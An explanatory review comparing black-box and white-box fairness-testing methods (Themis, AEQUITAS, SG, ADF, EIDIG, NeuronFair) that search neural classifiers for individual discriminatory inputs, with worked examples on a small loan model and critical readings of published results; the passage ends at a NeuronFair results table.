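# Black-box and white-box methods for finding discriminatory inputs in neural networks: what access to hidden layers buys and what it costs

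## What is a discriminatory input, and what can a tester see?

Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Fairness testing runs such models to look for discrimination. Much of this testing searches for discriminatory inputs, for which the model's decision changes when only a protected attribute changes. A protected attribute is a feature, such as sex, race or age, on which the decision should not depend. If a neural network refuses a loan to a woman and grants it to a man with an otherwise identical application, both applications are discriminatory inputs. Black-box methods send inputs to the model and look only at its decisions. White-box methods also use gradients, hidden-layer activations or weights. Researchers disagree about which approach finds more discriminatory inputs and which runs faster.

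### The definition

The test goes back to *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which built a tool called Themis around it. A tester can run the program on an applicant, change only the applicant's race, and run it again. If the decision changes, the program is at fault, and the tester doesn't need to know which decision was correct.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, give the formal version that most later work shares. An input x holds one value for each attribute, and D(x) is the label the model gives it. Then x is a discriminatory input if some other valid input x′ exists such that

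- x′ and x agree on every non-protected attribute,
- x′ and x differ on at least one protected attribute,
- D(x′) ≠ D(x).

The relation is symmetric, so x′ is a discriminatory input too. Each attribute's value only has to lie in its permitted range, so neither input has to describe a real person. Papers usually call such an input an individual discriminatory instance (IDI).

Group fairness, by contrast, compares the rates at which groups receive the favourable decision, and those rates can match even when individuals are treated differently. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups receive loans at the same rate, but savings affect the decision only for green applicants.

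The individual definition holds every other attribute fixed, so a network that never receives race as an input has no discriminatory inputs with respect to race, even if it receives a postcode that is a close proxy for race. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), lists this neglect of related features as the definition's main disadvantage.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

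Take a model with three inputs and the score

z = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.6s − 2.6

where a might be an income band and b a number of outstanding debts, both non-negative integers, and s is the protected attribute, 0 or 1. The model approves the loan when z is above 0.

| Applicant | z when s = 0 | z when s = 1 | Decisions | Discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | refuse, refuse | no |
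| a = 3, b = 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | refuse, approve | yes |
| a = 4, b = 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | approve, approve | no |

The protected attribute adds 0.6 to everyone's score, but it changes the decision only for applicants close to the cut-off. An applicant is a discriminatory input when 0.8a − 0.5b is above 2.0 and at most 2.6. These applicants lie in a thin strip along the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals. If a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9, seven of the 100 combinations fall inside the strip.

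Some published counts use a looser criterion that does not require the label to change. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) calls an input discriminatory when an entropy score exceeds 0.1 bit, and by that standard all 200 applications sampled from a German credit dataset count as discriminatory. The formula averages the predicted probabilities over all variants of an applicant and takes the entropy of the average. A network that returned 50% for every variant would therefore score the maximum of 1 bit without any decision changing. Something like this probably happened on the German data, where, by the paper's definitions, an applicant's lowest approval probability across the variants was on average 94% of the highest.

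### The discrimination check and its cost

A tester decides whether an input is discriminatory by running the model on every variant that differs only in protected attributes and checking whether the label changes. This check needs only labels, and white-box and black-box searches both rely on it. The tester can stop at the first change, so inputs that turn out not to be discriminatory require the most model runs.

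In the loan model, the check takes one extra query, meaning one more input row for the model to evaluate. With several protected attributes, the number of variants multiplies. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari protect four attributes of a US census dataset, with 71 ages, 5 races, 2 sexes and 42 countries of origin, for a total of 29,820 combinations per applicant. Zhang and colleagues also describe the computation as proportional to the number of combinations, but their printed pseudocode changes one protected attribute at a time. For the same four attributes, that would take at most 116 extra queries, but it would miss an applicant whose label changes only when two attributes, such as age and race, change together.

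Most experiments avoid the problem. They usually treat only one attribute as protected at a time, as Du and Chen (2025) point out in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, and many first group ages into a few bands.

### Why testers have to search

A tester could find every discriminatory input by checking all possible inputs, but some datasets allow too many. Du and Chen count the possible inputs for eight common datasets. The counts range from 9.2 million for a set of law-school records to 4.13 × 10^15 for KDD. The census data allow 4.81 billion possible inputs but contain only about 45,000 real records. At a thousand queries a second, checking the census space would take 56 days and KDD about 130,000 years. A graphics card running a small network in large batches might be a thousand times faster, which would cut these times to 80 minutes and 130 years. Exhaustive checking is therefore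 intractable for the larger spaces but not for some of the smaller ones, at least when the tester has the model on a local machine.

Finding one discriminatory input is often easy. In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sampled inputs at random and found that 1.4% to 31% were discriminatory, depending on the dataset and the protected attribute. But testers want many, because they commonly retrain the network on what they find, and they want them from different parts of the input space. At a rate of 1.4%, random sampling uses almost every query on an input that isn't discriminatory.

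### What happens inside a network

The networks in these experiments have an input layer that takes the attributes as numbers. Each neuron in the hidden layers computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights once, but the activations change with each input. The last layer produces output probabilities, and a decision rule turns those into a label. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) uses separate symbols for the score function and for the classifier that the rule creates from it, which is useful because changing a protected attribute can change the score without changing the label.

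The loan model is a network with no hidden layer. The standard conversion from a score z to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), gives the applicant with a = 3 and b = 0 a 45% probability of approval when s is 0 and 60% when s is 1. Approving applicants whose probability is above 50% is the same as approving those whose score is above 0.

An input gradient is the rate at which the output, or the training loss, changes with each input feature. For the loan model's z, it is 0.8 for a, −0.5 for b and 0.6 for s at every input. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient for an input feature is the product of the rates along each path to the output, summed over all paths. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a toy network in which one input reaches the output by two paths, with weights 0.5 and 0.5 on one and 1.0 and 0.2 on the other, so the gradient is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. Real networks apply a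 nonlinear function at each neuron, so their gradients vary from input to input. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for all features in one backward pass.

### Five levels of access

| What the tester sees | In the loan model, at a = 3, b = 0, s = 0 |
|---|---|
| Labels | refuse |
| Output probabilities | 45% for approval |
| Input gradients | 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6 (for z) |
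| Hidden-layer activations | none, as it has no hidden layer |
| Weights | 0.8, −0.5, 0.6 and the constant −2.6 |

A label shows which side of the decision boundary an input lies on. A probability also roughly indicates how far away the boundary is, and a gradient shows which changes to the input lead towards it. Activations show which neurons respond when only the protected attribute changes. A tester who has the weights and knows the architecture can compute everything else in the table.

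The terms "black-box" and "white-box" do not separate these levels clearly. ADF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses output probabilities and input gradients but not hidden neurons. Yet *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) classifies it as white-box testing "with full model access", alongside NeuronFair, which does read activations. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari even list MAFT as white-box, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it to use only inputs and output probabilities. Many "white-box" methods use input gradients but not hidden layers. When ADF beats a black-box method, the result is evidence about the value of gradients, not hidden layers.

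The table sorts methods by the information they use. The levels are less separate in practice, because a tester who can run backpropagation normally has the whole network loaded, including its weights.

Black-box methods differ in the outputs they need. Some need only labels, while others also use confidence scores. When LIMI (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Latent Imitator*) approximates the decision boundary, it discards generated samples on which the model's confidence is below 0.7. A tester could not do this with a lending service that returned only "approved" or "refused".

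A black-box tester also starts with some information. Themis requires a schema of valid inputs. Xiao and colleagues assume that the tester has sample data, the range of every attribute and the list of protected attributes, and call these the common assumptions of black-box fairness testing. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) goes further and assumes that the tester has the model's training data. An outside auditor may well lack that data, and would then be worse off than the published black-box results imply.

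### The two-phase search

Most search methods share a pattern that Chen and colleagues trace to AEQUITAS, a black-box tool from 2018. The global phase searches the input space for varied discriminatory inputs. It starts from a seed, often a real record, and applies the discrimination check. If the seed is not discriminatory, the method changes some non-protected attributes, moves any out-of-range value back into its permitted range, and checks again. ADF stops after ten rounds on a seed. Methods differ most in how they choose which attributes to change and in which direction. Some choose at random, some learn from earlier successes, and some follow the gradient.

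The local phase looks for more discriminatory inputs by making small changes to each one found so far. A network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs, so if two variants of an applicant fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, slightly altered copies of both probably do too.

In the loan model, a global search that starts at a = 2, b = 0 finds a discriminatory applicant as soon as it raises a by one. The local assumption holds less reliably. Adding one debt to the discriminatory applicant at a = 7, b = 6 gives another discriminatory applicant. But the applicant at a = 3, b = 0 is three steps from the nearest other discriminatory one, at a = 4, b = 2.

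A typical limit on tabular data is 1,000 inputs in the global phase and 1,000 neighbours for each discriminatory input found there, so a run can generate up to 1,001,000 inputs before the tester removes duplicates.

### The usual datasets, networks and measures

Five tabular datasets recur throughout the literature. Zheng and colleagues use them in this form:

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Records | Input columns | Protected attributes |
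|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (also called Census Income) | income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 13 | sex, race, age |
| German Credit | good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 20 | sex, age |
| Bank Marketing | whether a client takes a term deposit | 41,188 | 16 | age |
| COMPAS | reoffending | 5,278 | 400 | race |
| MEPS | need for health care | 15,675 | 137 | sex |

Different versions of a dataset can share a name, so two papers' results "on COMPAS" may come from searches of very different input spaces. COMPAS has 400 columns here because the encoding gives each possible value of an attribute its own column, while Du and Chen use a version with 13 features. MEPS has 137 columns for Zheng and colleagues and 40 for Xiao and colleagues.

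The networks are small and fully connected, so every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. For Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, the usual design has five hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons, with about 4,000 parameters in total. For COMPAS and MEPS, Zheng and colleagues use eight hidden layers, the widest with 256 neurons. Training also differs. Zhang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on German Credit, against 78% for Wang and colleagues and 69% for Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari. A perfect score on a small, noisy dataset most likely means the network memorised the rows, and its decision boundary may be quite different from that of a network that did not.

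Papers mainly compare methods by the number of distinct discriminatory inputs found, the success rate and the speed. The success rate is the number found divided by the number of distinct inputs the method generated. Speed is the number found per second, though some papers report seconds per thousand found instead. On the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, Zhang and colleagues' ADF generated 259,227 distinct inputs, of which 47,644 were discriminatory, a success rate of 18%. When Xiao and colleagues ran ADF on the same dataset and attribute with a one-hour limit, it found 11,540 discriminatory inputs, or 3.2 per second.

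## What did gradients add to the first searches that used only inputs and outputs?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published three methods that look for discriminatory inputs using only a model's inputs and outputs: Themis, AEQUITAS and Symbolic Generation (SG). They tested these methods mostly on programs and models simpler than deep neural networks. ADF, published in 2020, added input gradients and was reported to find about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS on the same networks. Much of that difference comes from how the experiment counted attempts, but the gradient did help, most clearly in the local phase of the search and in speed.

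### Themis samples at random

Galhotra and colleagues designed Themis to measure how often a program discriminates, rather than to collect examples. The tester supplies the program, a schema of valid inputs, a confidence level and an acceptable error. Themis then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random permitted value for every attribute.
2. Run the discrimination check on the result.
3. Update p, the share of draws so far that were discriminatory, and stop if the margin of error is small enough.

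The margin of error is z*√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the proportion of inputs that are discriminatory, r is the number of draws, and z* is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 1.4% of a network's inputs are discriminatory, the lowest rate Zheng and colleagues measured, Themis needs about 2,100 draws to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. Those draws would include about 30 discriminatory inputs. That is enough for an auditor who wants only the rate, but a developer who wants 10,000 examples for retraining would need about 700,000 draws.

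Themis saves some work by storing results, so that it never runs the same input twice, and by skipping some combinations of protected attributes. If a program discriminates by sex more often than the tester's threshold allows, it must also do so by sex and race together, because every input whose label changes with sex also counts toward the combination. Skipping such combinations shrank the set of test inputs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average. But this only helps a tester who wants to know which attributes matter, not one looking for the next discriminatory input, because Themis draws each input without using the results of earlier ones.

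Because random sampling draws inputs uniformly, the share of discriminatory inputs in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole input space. Directed searches lose this advantage, so AEQUITAS and ADF both went back to random sampling to estimate how much a model discriminated overall.

### AEQUITAS learns which steps work

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, kept random sampling for the global phase and added the local phase. If even 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 500 random draws have a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

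AEQUITAS comes in three versions. The most effective, "fully-directed", takes a series of steps from each discriminatory input that the global phase found:

1. Pick a non-protected attribute. At first, all have the same probability.
2. Pick a direction, up or down. At first, each has a probability of 50%.
3. Change the attribute by one unit and run the discrimination check.
4. If the new input is discriminatory, make that attribute slightly more likely in future and raise the probability of that direction by 0.001. If not, lower the probability of that direction by 0.001.

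The next step starts from the changed input, even if the change has moved it out of the discriminatory region. When AEQUITAS moves on to another discriminatory input, it keeps the probabilities it has learned, so every input shares one set.

The loan model from the previous section shows why sharing probabilities across applicants is a problem. From the discriminatory applicant at a = 7, b = 6, adding a debt leads to another discriminatory applicant, but removing one doesn't. At a = 7, b = 7, removing a debt leads to one, but adding a debt doesn't. AEQUITAS keeps one probability for the direction of b, so success with the first applicant makes it more likely to change b in the wrong direction for the second. In a deep network, the decision boundary bends, and an attribute that hardly matters for one applicant can decide the outcome for another. Zhang and colleagues blame the shared probabilities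 for AEQUITAS's weak results on networks.

Learning is also slow. If the probability of choosing a direction changes by 0.001 at a time, it takes 500 successes in a row to rise from 50% to 100%. Larger changes could prevent the search from ever reaching some regions, and Udeshi and colleagues leave users to find a good value by experiment.

AEQUITAS was tested on six classifiers trained on US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. It did best on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, that other researchers had designed to be fair: 70% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory, against 3.5% for random sampling. On the only neural network of the six, just 2.9% were discriminatory, about eight times the 0.35% for random sampling. The time needed to find 10,000 discriminatory inputs for that network fell from 6,157 seconds to 208, the largest saving on any of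 the classifiers.

AEQUITAS also had a low rate on an ordinary support vector machine, 1.2%. Random sampling suggests that both it and the network had few discriminatory inputs to find.

### SG imitates the model with a decision tree

*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues at IBM, 2018) adapted symbolic execution, an established method for testing ordinary software. Symbolic execution runs a program on an input and records the condition at each branch, such as "x + y > 0". It then negates one condition and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to find an input that takes the other branch. This avoids the redundant tests that the IBM team saw in Themis, whose random inputs often follow the same path through a program.

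A neural network doesn't have readable branches of this kind, so SG builds a substitute, without needing access to the inside of the network. It uses LIME, a tool that explains a single prediction by sampling points around the input, collecting the model's outputs for them and fitting a simple model to the results. In SG, the simple model is a decision tree, and the conditions on the path through the tree replace the program's branches. Each condition has a confidence value.

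SG keeps a ranked queue of inputs, which it starts with training records. It first sorts these into clusters of similar records and draws from each cluster in turn, so that the search doesn't stay in one region. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the highest-ranked input from the queue and run the discrimination check.
2. Fit a decision tree around it and read off the conditions on its path.
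3. If the input is discriminatory, negate one low-confidence condition on a non-protected attribute and keep all the others. The solver supplies a new input. Repeat for each such condition.
4. Whether or not it is discriminatory, also negate high-confidence conditions on non-protected attributes one at a time. Keep the conditions higher on the path and drop those lower down.
5. Add the new inputs to the queue. Those from step 3 rank first, then unused training records, then those from step 4.

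Low-confidence conditions have little effect on the decision, so negating one will probably leave a discriminatory input discriminatory. Negating a high-confidence condition moves the search to a different part of the input space.

The solver satisfies the tree's conditions, but the tree only approximates the model, so SG can miss discriminatory inputs. Suppose SG fits a tree around the loan applicant at a = 2, b = 0, and the path to "refuse" has one condition, that a is at most 3. SG negates this condition, so the solver must find an applicant with a above 3. If it leaves b at 0, it can return any value of a from 4 to 9, and the loan model approves all of these applicants whatever their protected attribute. SG has then missed the discriminatory applicant at a = 3. A more detailed tree that also split on the protected attribute might have led SG to it.

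Agarwal and colleagues found 3.72 times as many discriminatory inputs as Themis across eight datasets. The models were all logistic regressions, which have a flat decision boundary like the loan model's, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks. The method appeared at a software engineering conference the following year as *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019). Zhang and colleagues later suggested that SG's trees are far from accurate for deep networks. SG is also slow, because each input it takes from the queue requires new model queries, a new tree and several calls to the solver.

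### ADF's global phase moves two inputs together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, introduced ADF, short for Adversarial Discrimination Finder. They borrowed from research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input, such as an image, so that a network mislabels it. One of the simplest attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, changes an input x to

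x + ε · sign(∇J)

where ε is the step size and ∇J is the input gradient of the training loss J. The loss rises as the network's confidence in the given label falls, so every feature moves in the direction that makes that label less likely.

An attack like this can push an applicant across the decision boundary, but the variant of the applicant with a different protected attribute may cross at the same time, and then neither is discriminatory. ADF therefore uses the gradients for both to guide its search. Five years later, Du and Chen still described changing such a pair together as the key step in generating fairness tests.

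The global phase works as follows:

1. Sort the dataset into clusters of similar records, usually four, and take seeds from each cluster in turn.
2. Run the discrimination check on the seed x. If it is discriminatory, store it and go on to the next seed.
3. Otherwise, run the network on all variants of x and choose x′, the one whose output probability differs most from that of x.
4. Compute the loss gradient at x and at x′. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for a non-protected attribute, change that attribute by one unit in that direction in both inputs. Leave the other attributes alone.
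5. Move any out-of-range value back to the nearest permitted value and return to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

The check on x found no change of label, so x and x′ begin on the same side of the boundary. Since their outputs are as far apart as possible, one of them is probably much closer to the boundary than the other. If both move towards it, the closer one should cross first, putting the pair on opposite sides.

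Zhang and colleagues justify the same-sign rule differently. They want to increase the difference between the two outputs, and they argue that the gradient of this difference is zero for attributes on which the two outputs' gradients have the same sign. But it is zero only if those two gradients are equal, and gradients with the same sign can differ in size. The rule is easier to defend as a way of moving both inputs towards the boundary.

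One round is enough for the loan model. The model refuses the applicant with a = 2, b = 0 and s = 0, and it also refuses the only variant, which has s = 1. If p is the probability of approval, the usual loss for the label "refuse" is −ln(1 − p). Its derivative is 0.8p with respect to a and −0.5p with respect to b.

| Input | z | p | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (s = 0) | −1.0 | 27% | 0.22 | −0.13 |
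| x′ (s = 1) | −0.4 | 40% | 0.32 | −0.20 |

The signs agree for both attributes, so ADF raises a to 3 and lowers b to −1. An applicant can't have a negative number of debts, so ADF sets b back to 0. The resulting applicant, with a = 3 and b = 0, is a discriminatory input.

ADF can also step too far. The applicant at a = 4, b = 3 is not discriminatory, but one with the same income band and one debt fewer is. ADF changes both attributes at once and lands on a = 5, b = 2, where the model approves both variants. The next steps lead further away if ADF still measures the loss against the original decision, while the next step leads back to the start if it uses the new decision. Either way, it uses up its ten rounds without success. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a step size can be too large, and they use one unit because their attributes are all categorical.

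The ADF paper gives an example from the census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The seed is a man who works 40 hours a week and whose country of origin is missing, which the dataset records as code 100. One round changes five of his 13 attributes. Four move by one unit, including his hours, which rise to 41. The gradient also points toward a lower country code, and since the highest valid code is 39, ADF changes 100 to 39. The resulting input is discriminatory. However, country codes have no natural order, so changing "missing" to country 39 is not a small step, and it may have contributed more to the result than the gradient's direction did.

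### The local phase uses the gradient the other way round

Once ADF has a discriminatory pair, it favors changing attributes that have little influence on the output, to keep the two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. For each non-protected attribute i, it adds the absolute values of the two inputs' gradients, |gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|, and takes the reciprocal. It then scales the reciprocals to sum to 1 and uses them as the probabilities of picking each attribute. It moves the chosen attribute up or down with equal probability.

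In the census example, the probabilities come out like this:

| Attribute | Probability of being picked |
|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 61.2% |
| Country of origin | 13.1% |
| The ten other non-protected attributes together | 25.6% |
| Sex (protected) | 0% |

ADF picks hours and lowers them from 41 to 40, which gives another discriminatory input. Hours and country probably rank highest because each has many possible values, so a one-unit change has little effect on the network. Many of the neighbours ADF finds for this man will therefore be the same man with slightly different working hours.

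The global phase uses only the signs of the gradient, so an attribute with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. The local phase uses only the sizes of the gradient's entries.

In the loan model, the sizes are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5, so ADF picks a 38% of the time and b 62% of the time. From the discriminatory applicant at a = 7, b = 6, adding a debt is the only one of the four possible steps that leads to another discriminatory applicant. A search that chose each step with equal probability would add a debt 25% of the time, while ADF does so 31% of the time. The advantage can be much larger in a real network, where attributes differ more in their influence. The census probabilities imply that a one-unit change in the most influential attributes affects the loss a few hundred times more than a one-unit change in hours.

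AEQUITAS also picks attributes by probability in its local phase, but it learns the probabilities by trial and error and uses the same ones for every input. ADF computes new probabilities for each input with two backward passes.

### Where the factor of 25 comes from

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with AEQUITAS and SG on three tabular datasets. They used the published code for AEQUITAS and wrote their own version of SG because its code was not available. ADF and AEQUITAS each had the usual two-phase budget of 1,000 global attempts and 1,000 local attempts per discriminatory input found, except on German Credit, where each had only 600 global attempts.

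| Dataset and protected attribute | Global phase: AEQUITAS | Global phase: ADF | Both phases: AEQUITAS | Both phases: ADF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 | 658 | 6,045 | 256,980 | 43 |
| Census, race | 95 | 456 | 4,737 | 139,179 | 29 |
| Census, sex | 37 | 334 | 2,930 | 47,644 | 16 |
| Bank, age | 43 | 872 | 8,949 | 364,758 | 41 |
| Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 38,479 | 233,664 | 6 |
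| Credit, sex | 47 | 451 | 4,996 | 73,497 | 15 |

The columns show the number of discriminatory inputs found, and the six ratios average 25. ADF also had a higher average success rate, 41% compared with 18%.

These budgets favour a method that does well in the global phase by giving it more local attempts. On the census data with sex as the protected attribute, ADF got 334,000 and AEQUITAS 37,000. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured, ADF's search would have taken about an hour and AEQUITAS's about eight minutes. To find the same number of discriminatory inputs, ADF needed about half as much time as AEQUITAS. That twofold speedup is a better guide to what a tester with limited time would gain, though it may understate the gain in long searches. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods more seeds, AEQUITAS found fewer new discriminatory inputs per seed, while ADF's yield held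 steady.

Attempts in the global phase were also unequal. An AEQUITAS attempt is one random input and one discrimination check, while an ADF attempt starts from a real record and changes it in up to ten rounds, with a check in each round. When race was protected, ADF gave up on 544 of the 1,000 census records after ten checks each, so it must have made at least 5,900 checks to find its 456 discriminatory inputs. Zhang and colleagues estimated from random samples that 9.75% of all possible inputs to this network were discriminatory. At that rate, random sampling would find 456 after about 4,700 checks, without computing any gradients.

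ADF did much better on Bank Marketing. It found 872 discriminatory inputs with at most 10,000 checks, while random sampling, with a 4.6% success rate, would have needed about 19,000 to find as many. The gradient therefore cut the number of checks by about half or more in one case and saved none in another. ADF's discriminatory inputs are probably also closer to real records, because its search starts from real records, but these counts don't measure that.

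Comparing gradient steps with random steps from the same starting records would better isolate what gradients add. Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison for text classifiers, but not for tabular data.

The evidence for the local phase is stronger. Zhang and colleagues started all three methods from the same discriminatory inputs and let each generate 1,000 neighbours per input. ADF found on average 2.5 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS and 1.3 times as many as SG. Differences in starting points or number of attempts cannot explain this. ADF's lead over AEQUITAS is smallest on German Credit with age protected (750 against 448) and largest on the census data with race protected (526 against 153).

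### Against SG, the gain was mostly speed

SG mixes its two phases in one queue, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with ADF over a fixed 500 seconds. ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs on average, but the success rates were almost the same, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG. SG's rate was slightly higher in five of the six cases, and ADF's average is higher only because of its result on German Credit with age as the protected attribute.

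This is surprising if SG's trees are as inaccurate as Zhang and colleagues suspect. SG's ranking may partly explain it, since SG tests neighbours of known discriminatory inputs first and so does much of its searching where it is likely to succeed. When both methods started from the same records in the global phase, ADF found 4.2 times as many discriminatory inputs as SG.

Even so, over the whole search, the tree that SG built only from inputs and outputs led to discriminatory inputs about as reliably as ADF's gradient did, but it took much longer to build. To find 1,000 discriminatory inputs, SG needed between 322 and 2,128 seconds. ADF needed between 59 and 107, about a seventh of SG's time on average. Some of this gap may come from Zhang and colleagues' reimplementation of SG, which they had no original code to check against.

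### EIDIG makes the gradient search cheaper

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, by a different team (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), introduced EIDIG, which keeps ADF's two phases but makes three changes. Wang and colleagues, who later built MAFT on the same algorithm, describe these changes in detail.

First, EIDIG uses the gradient of the output probability instead of the loss. This saves one stage of the backward pass but barely changes the search. In a network with a single output probability F, the loss depends on the input only through F, so by the chain rule

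∂J/∂xᵢ = (dJ/dF) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)

The factor dJ/dF is the same for every attribute of a given input, so switching between the two gradients preserves the attributes' relative influence and either keeps all the signs or reverses all of them. EIDIG accounts for a possible reversal by moving in whichever direction lowers the network's confidence in its current label.

The second change is momentum in the global phase. At each round, EIDIG halves the accumulated gradient and adds the new one, separately for x and x′. It then compares the signs of the accumulated gradients. This is meant to smooth out erratic changes of direction and help the search leave places where it would otherwise get stuck. The search can still get stuck, though. For the loan applicant at a = 4, b = 3, the new gradient always outweighs what remains of the old one, so EIDIG jumps back and forth across the discriminatory strip,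 as ADF can.

The third change reduces computation in the local phase. Each local step changes a single attribute by one unit, so the gradients before and after it are usually similar. EIDIG therefore reuses the same attribute probabilities for several steps (five in Wang and colleagues' setting). To generate 1,000 neighbours, ADF computes 2,000 gradients, one for each input of the pair at every step, while EIDIG needs only about 400. EIDIG still has to check for discrimination at every step, so the total time falls proportionally less than the number of gradients.

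Zhang, Zhang and Zhang reported that EIDIG found 19.11% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and was 121.49% faster, or about 2.2 times as fast. When Wang and colleagues ran EIDIG and ADF again in 2024, EIDIG was still about twice as fast, but the two methods did not differ significantly in how many discriminatory inputs they found. In a smaller trial, EIDIG's success rate was slightly lower than ADF's, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the outdated gradients that EIDIG uses for most of its local steps.

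## What do hidden-layer activations add to gradients?

ADF and EIDIG compute gradients through a network's hidden layers but do not use the activations of individual neurons. NeuronFair, which Zheng and colleagues presented in 2022, uses these activations to guide its search. On the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, it found about twice as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG. No experiment shows that the activations caused this gain, and the gain mostly disappeared in later comparisons. Activations have been more useful for locating discrimination inside a network, although repairs based on them have had mixed results.

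### How NeuronFair picks biased neurons

Before it searches, NeuronFair looks for the layer that reacts most to the protected attribute:

1. Take real records and make a copy of each that differs only in the protected attribute.
2. Run each pair through the network. For every hidden neuron, take the absolute difference between its two activations and average this over all pairs.
3. Squash each average with the tanh function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.
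4. For each layer, draw a curve of the share of neurons whose squashed difference exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises from 0 in steps of 0.005.
5. Choose the layer with the largest area under its curve.
6. Draw the line y = x across that layer's curve. The threshold at which they meet is the cut-off, and the neurons above it are the biased neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons with squashed differences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Three-quarters of the differences exceed any threshold below 0.3, half exceed a threshold between 0.3 and 0.6, and a quarter exceed one between 0.6 and 0.9. The area is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.45. The curve meets the line at 0.5, because half of the differences exceed 0.5, so the neurons with differences of 0.9 and 0.6 count as biased.

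The area equals the average of the squashed differences, apart from a small error from the step size, so Step 5 picks the layer whose neurons react most on average. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, this was the second hidden layer, with an area of 0.75. The procedure counted 24 of that layer's 32 neurons as biased, so it did not single out a few neurons.

The measure also depends on scale. A neuron whose activation goes from 100 to 102 counts as more biased than one that goes from 0 to 1. And a neuron's activation can change a lot without affecting the decision if later layers give it little weight.

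### How it searches

NeuronFair keeps the two phases of ADF but replaces the output loss with a sum over the biased neurons:

J = −Σ a′ₖ ln aₖ

Here aₖ is the activation of neuron k for the input x, and a′ₖ is its activation for the variant x′. In each round of the global phase, NeuronFair checks for discrimination and stops if it finds any. Otherwise it computes the gradient of J for x and x′, adds a tenth of the gradient accumulated so far to each, and sums the two. It then moves every non-protected attribute by one unit in the direction of the sum. When the two gradients disagree about an attribute's direction, ADF leaves the attribute unchanged, while NeuronFair follows the larger gradient.

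To make the search more varied, NeuronFair adds a random 5% of the layer's neurons to J and redraws them every ten rounds. In a layer of 32 neurons, 5% is only one or two, so if 24 are already in the sum, the random draw will often change nothing.

Zheng and colleagues say they aim to increase the activation differences in the biased neurons, but the printed formula for J has the form of cross-entropy, a standard training loss for probabilities, and doesn't measure those differences. If a neuron's activation is 0.1 for x and 0.9 for x′, its term is 2.07. Swapping the two values lowers the term to 0.01, although the difference is the same. Two equal activations of 0.4 give 0.37. Raising J may therefore do little to increase the difference between the two inputs' activations.

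The local phase also uses the gradient of J, and as in ADF, attributes with small gradients are the most likely to change. But NeuronFair moves them in the gradient's direction instead of a random one, and it can change several attributes at once or none. It also turns the gradients into probabilities with a softmax, which exaggerates their differences. If two attributes have gradients of 0.1 and 0.2, ADF picks the first twice as often as the second, while NeuronFair's softmax gives the first a probability of 99%.

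### Does a shorter path help?

Zheng and colleagues argue that starting the gradient from a middle layer shortens the chain of derivatives, which saves time and makes the gradient less likely to vanish. If each layer multiplied the gradient by 0.5, six layers would shrink it to 1/64 of its size, but two layers would shrink it only to 1/4.

Neurons whose activation is zero can also block the gradient completely. The usual network for Adult narrows to four neurons just before the output. If all four have zero activation for some input, the output's gradient is exactly zero, and ADF has no direction to follow. A search that starts from the second layer avoids this bottleneck.

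The argument is weaker when gradients are small but not zero. ADF's global phase uses only the gradients' signs, and its local phase rescales their sizes into probabilities that sum to 1. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor changes neither the signs nor the probabilities, unless the computer rounds the gradients to zero. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the gradients of ADF or EIDIG vanished. The time saved is also limited, because every discrimination check still runs the whole network.

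### The reported gains

Zheng and colleagues report these numbers of distinct discriminatory inputs:

| Dataset and protected attribute | AEQUITAS | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 1,995 | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 |
| Adult, race | 13,132 | 57,716 | 88,650 | 172,995 |
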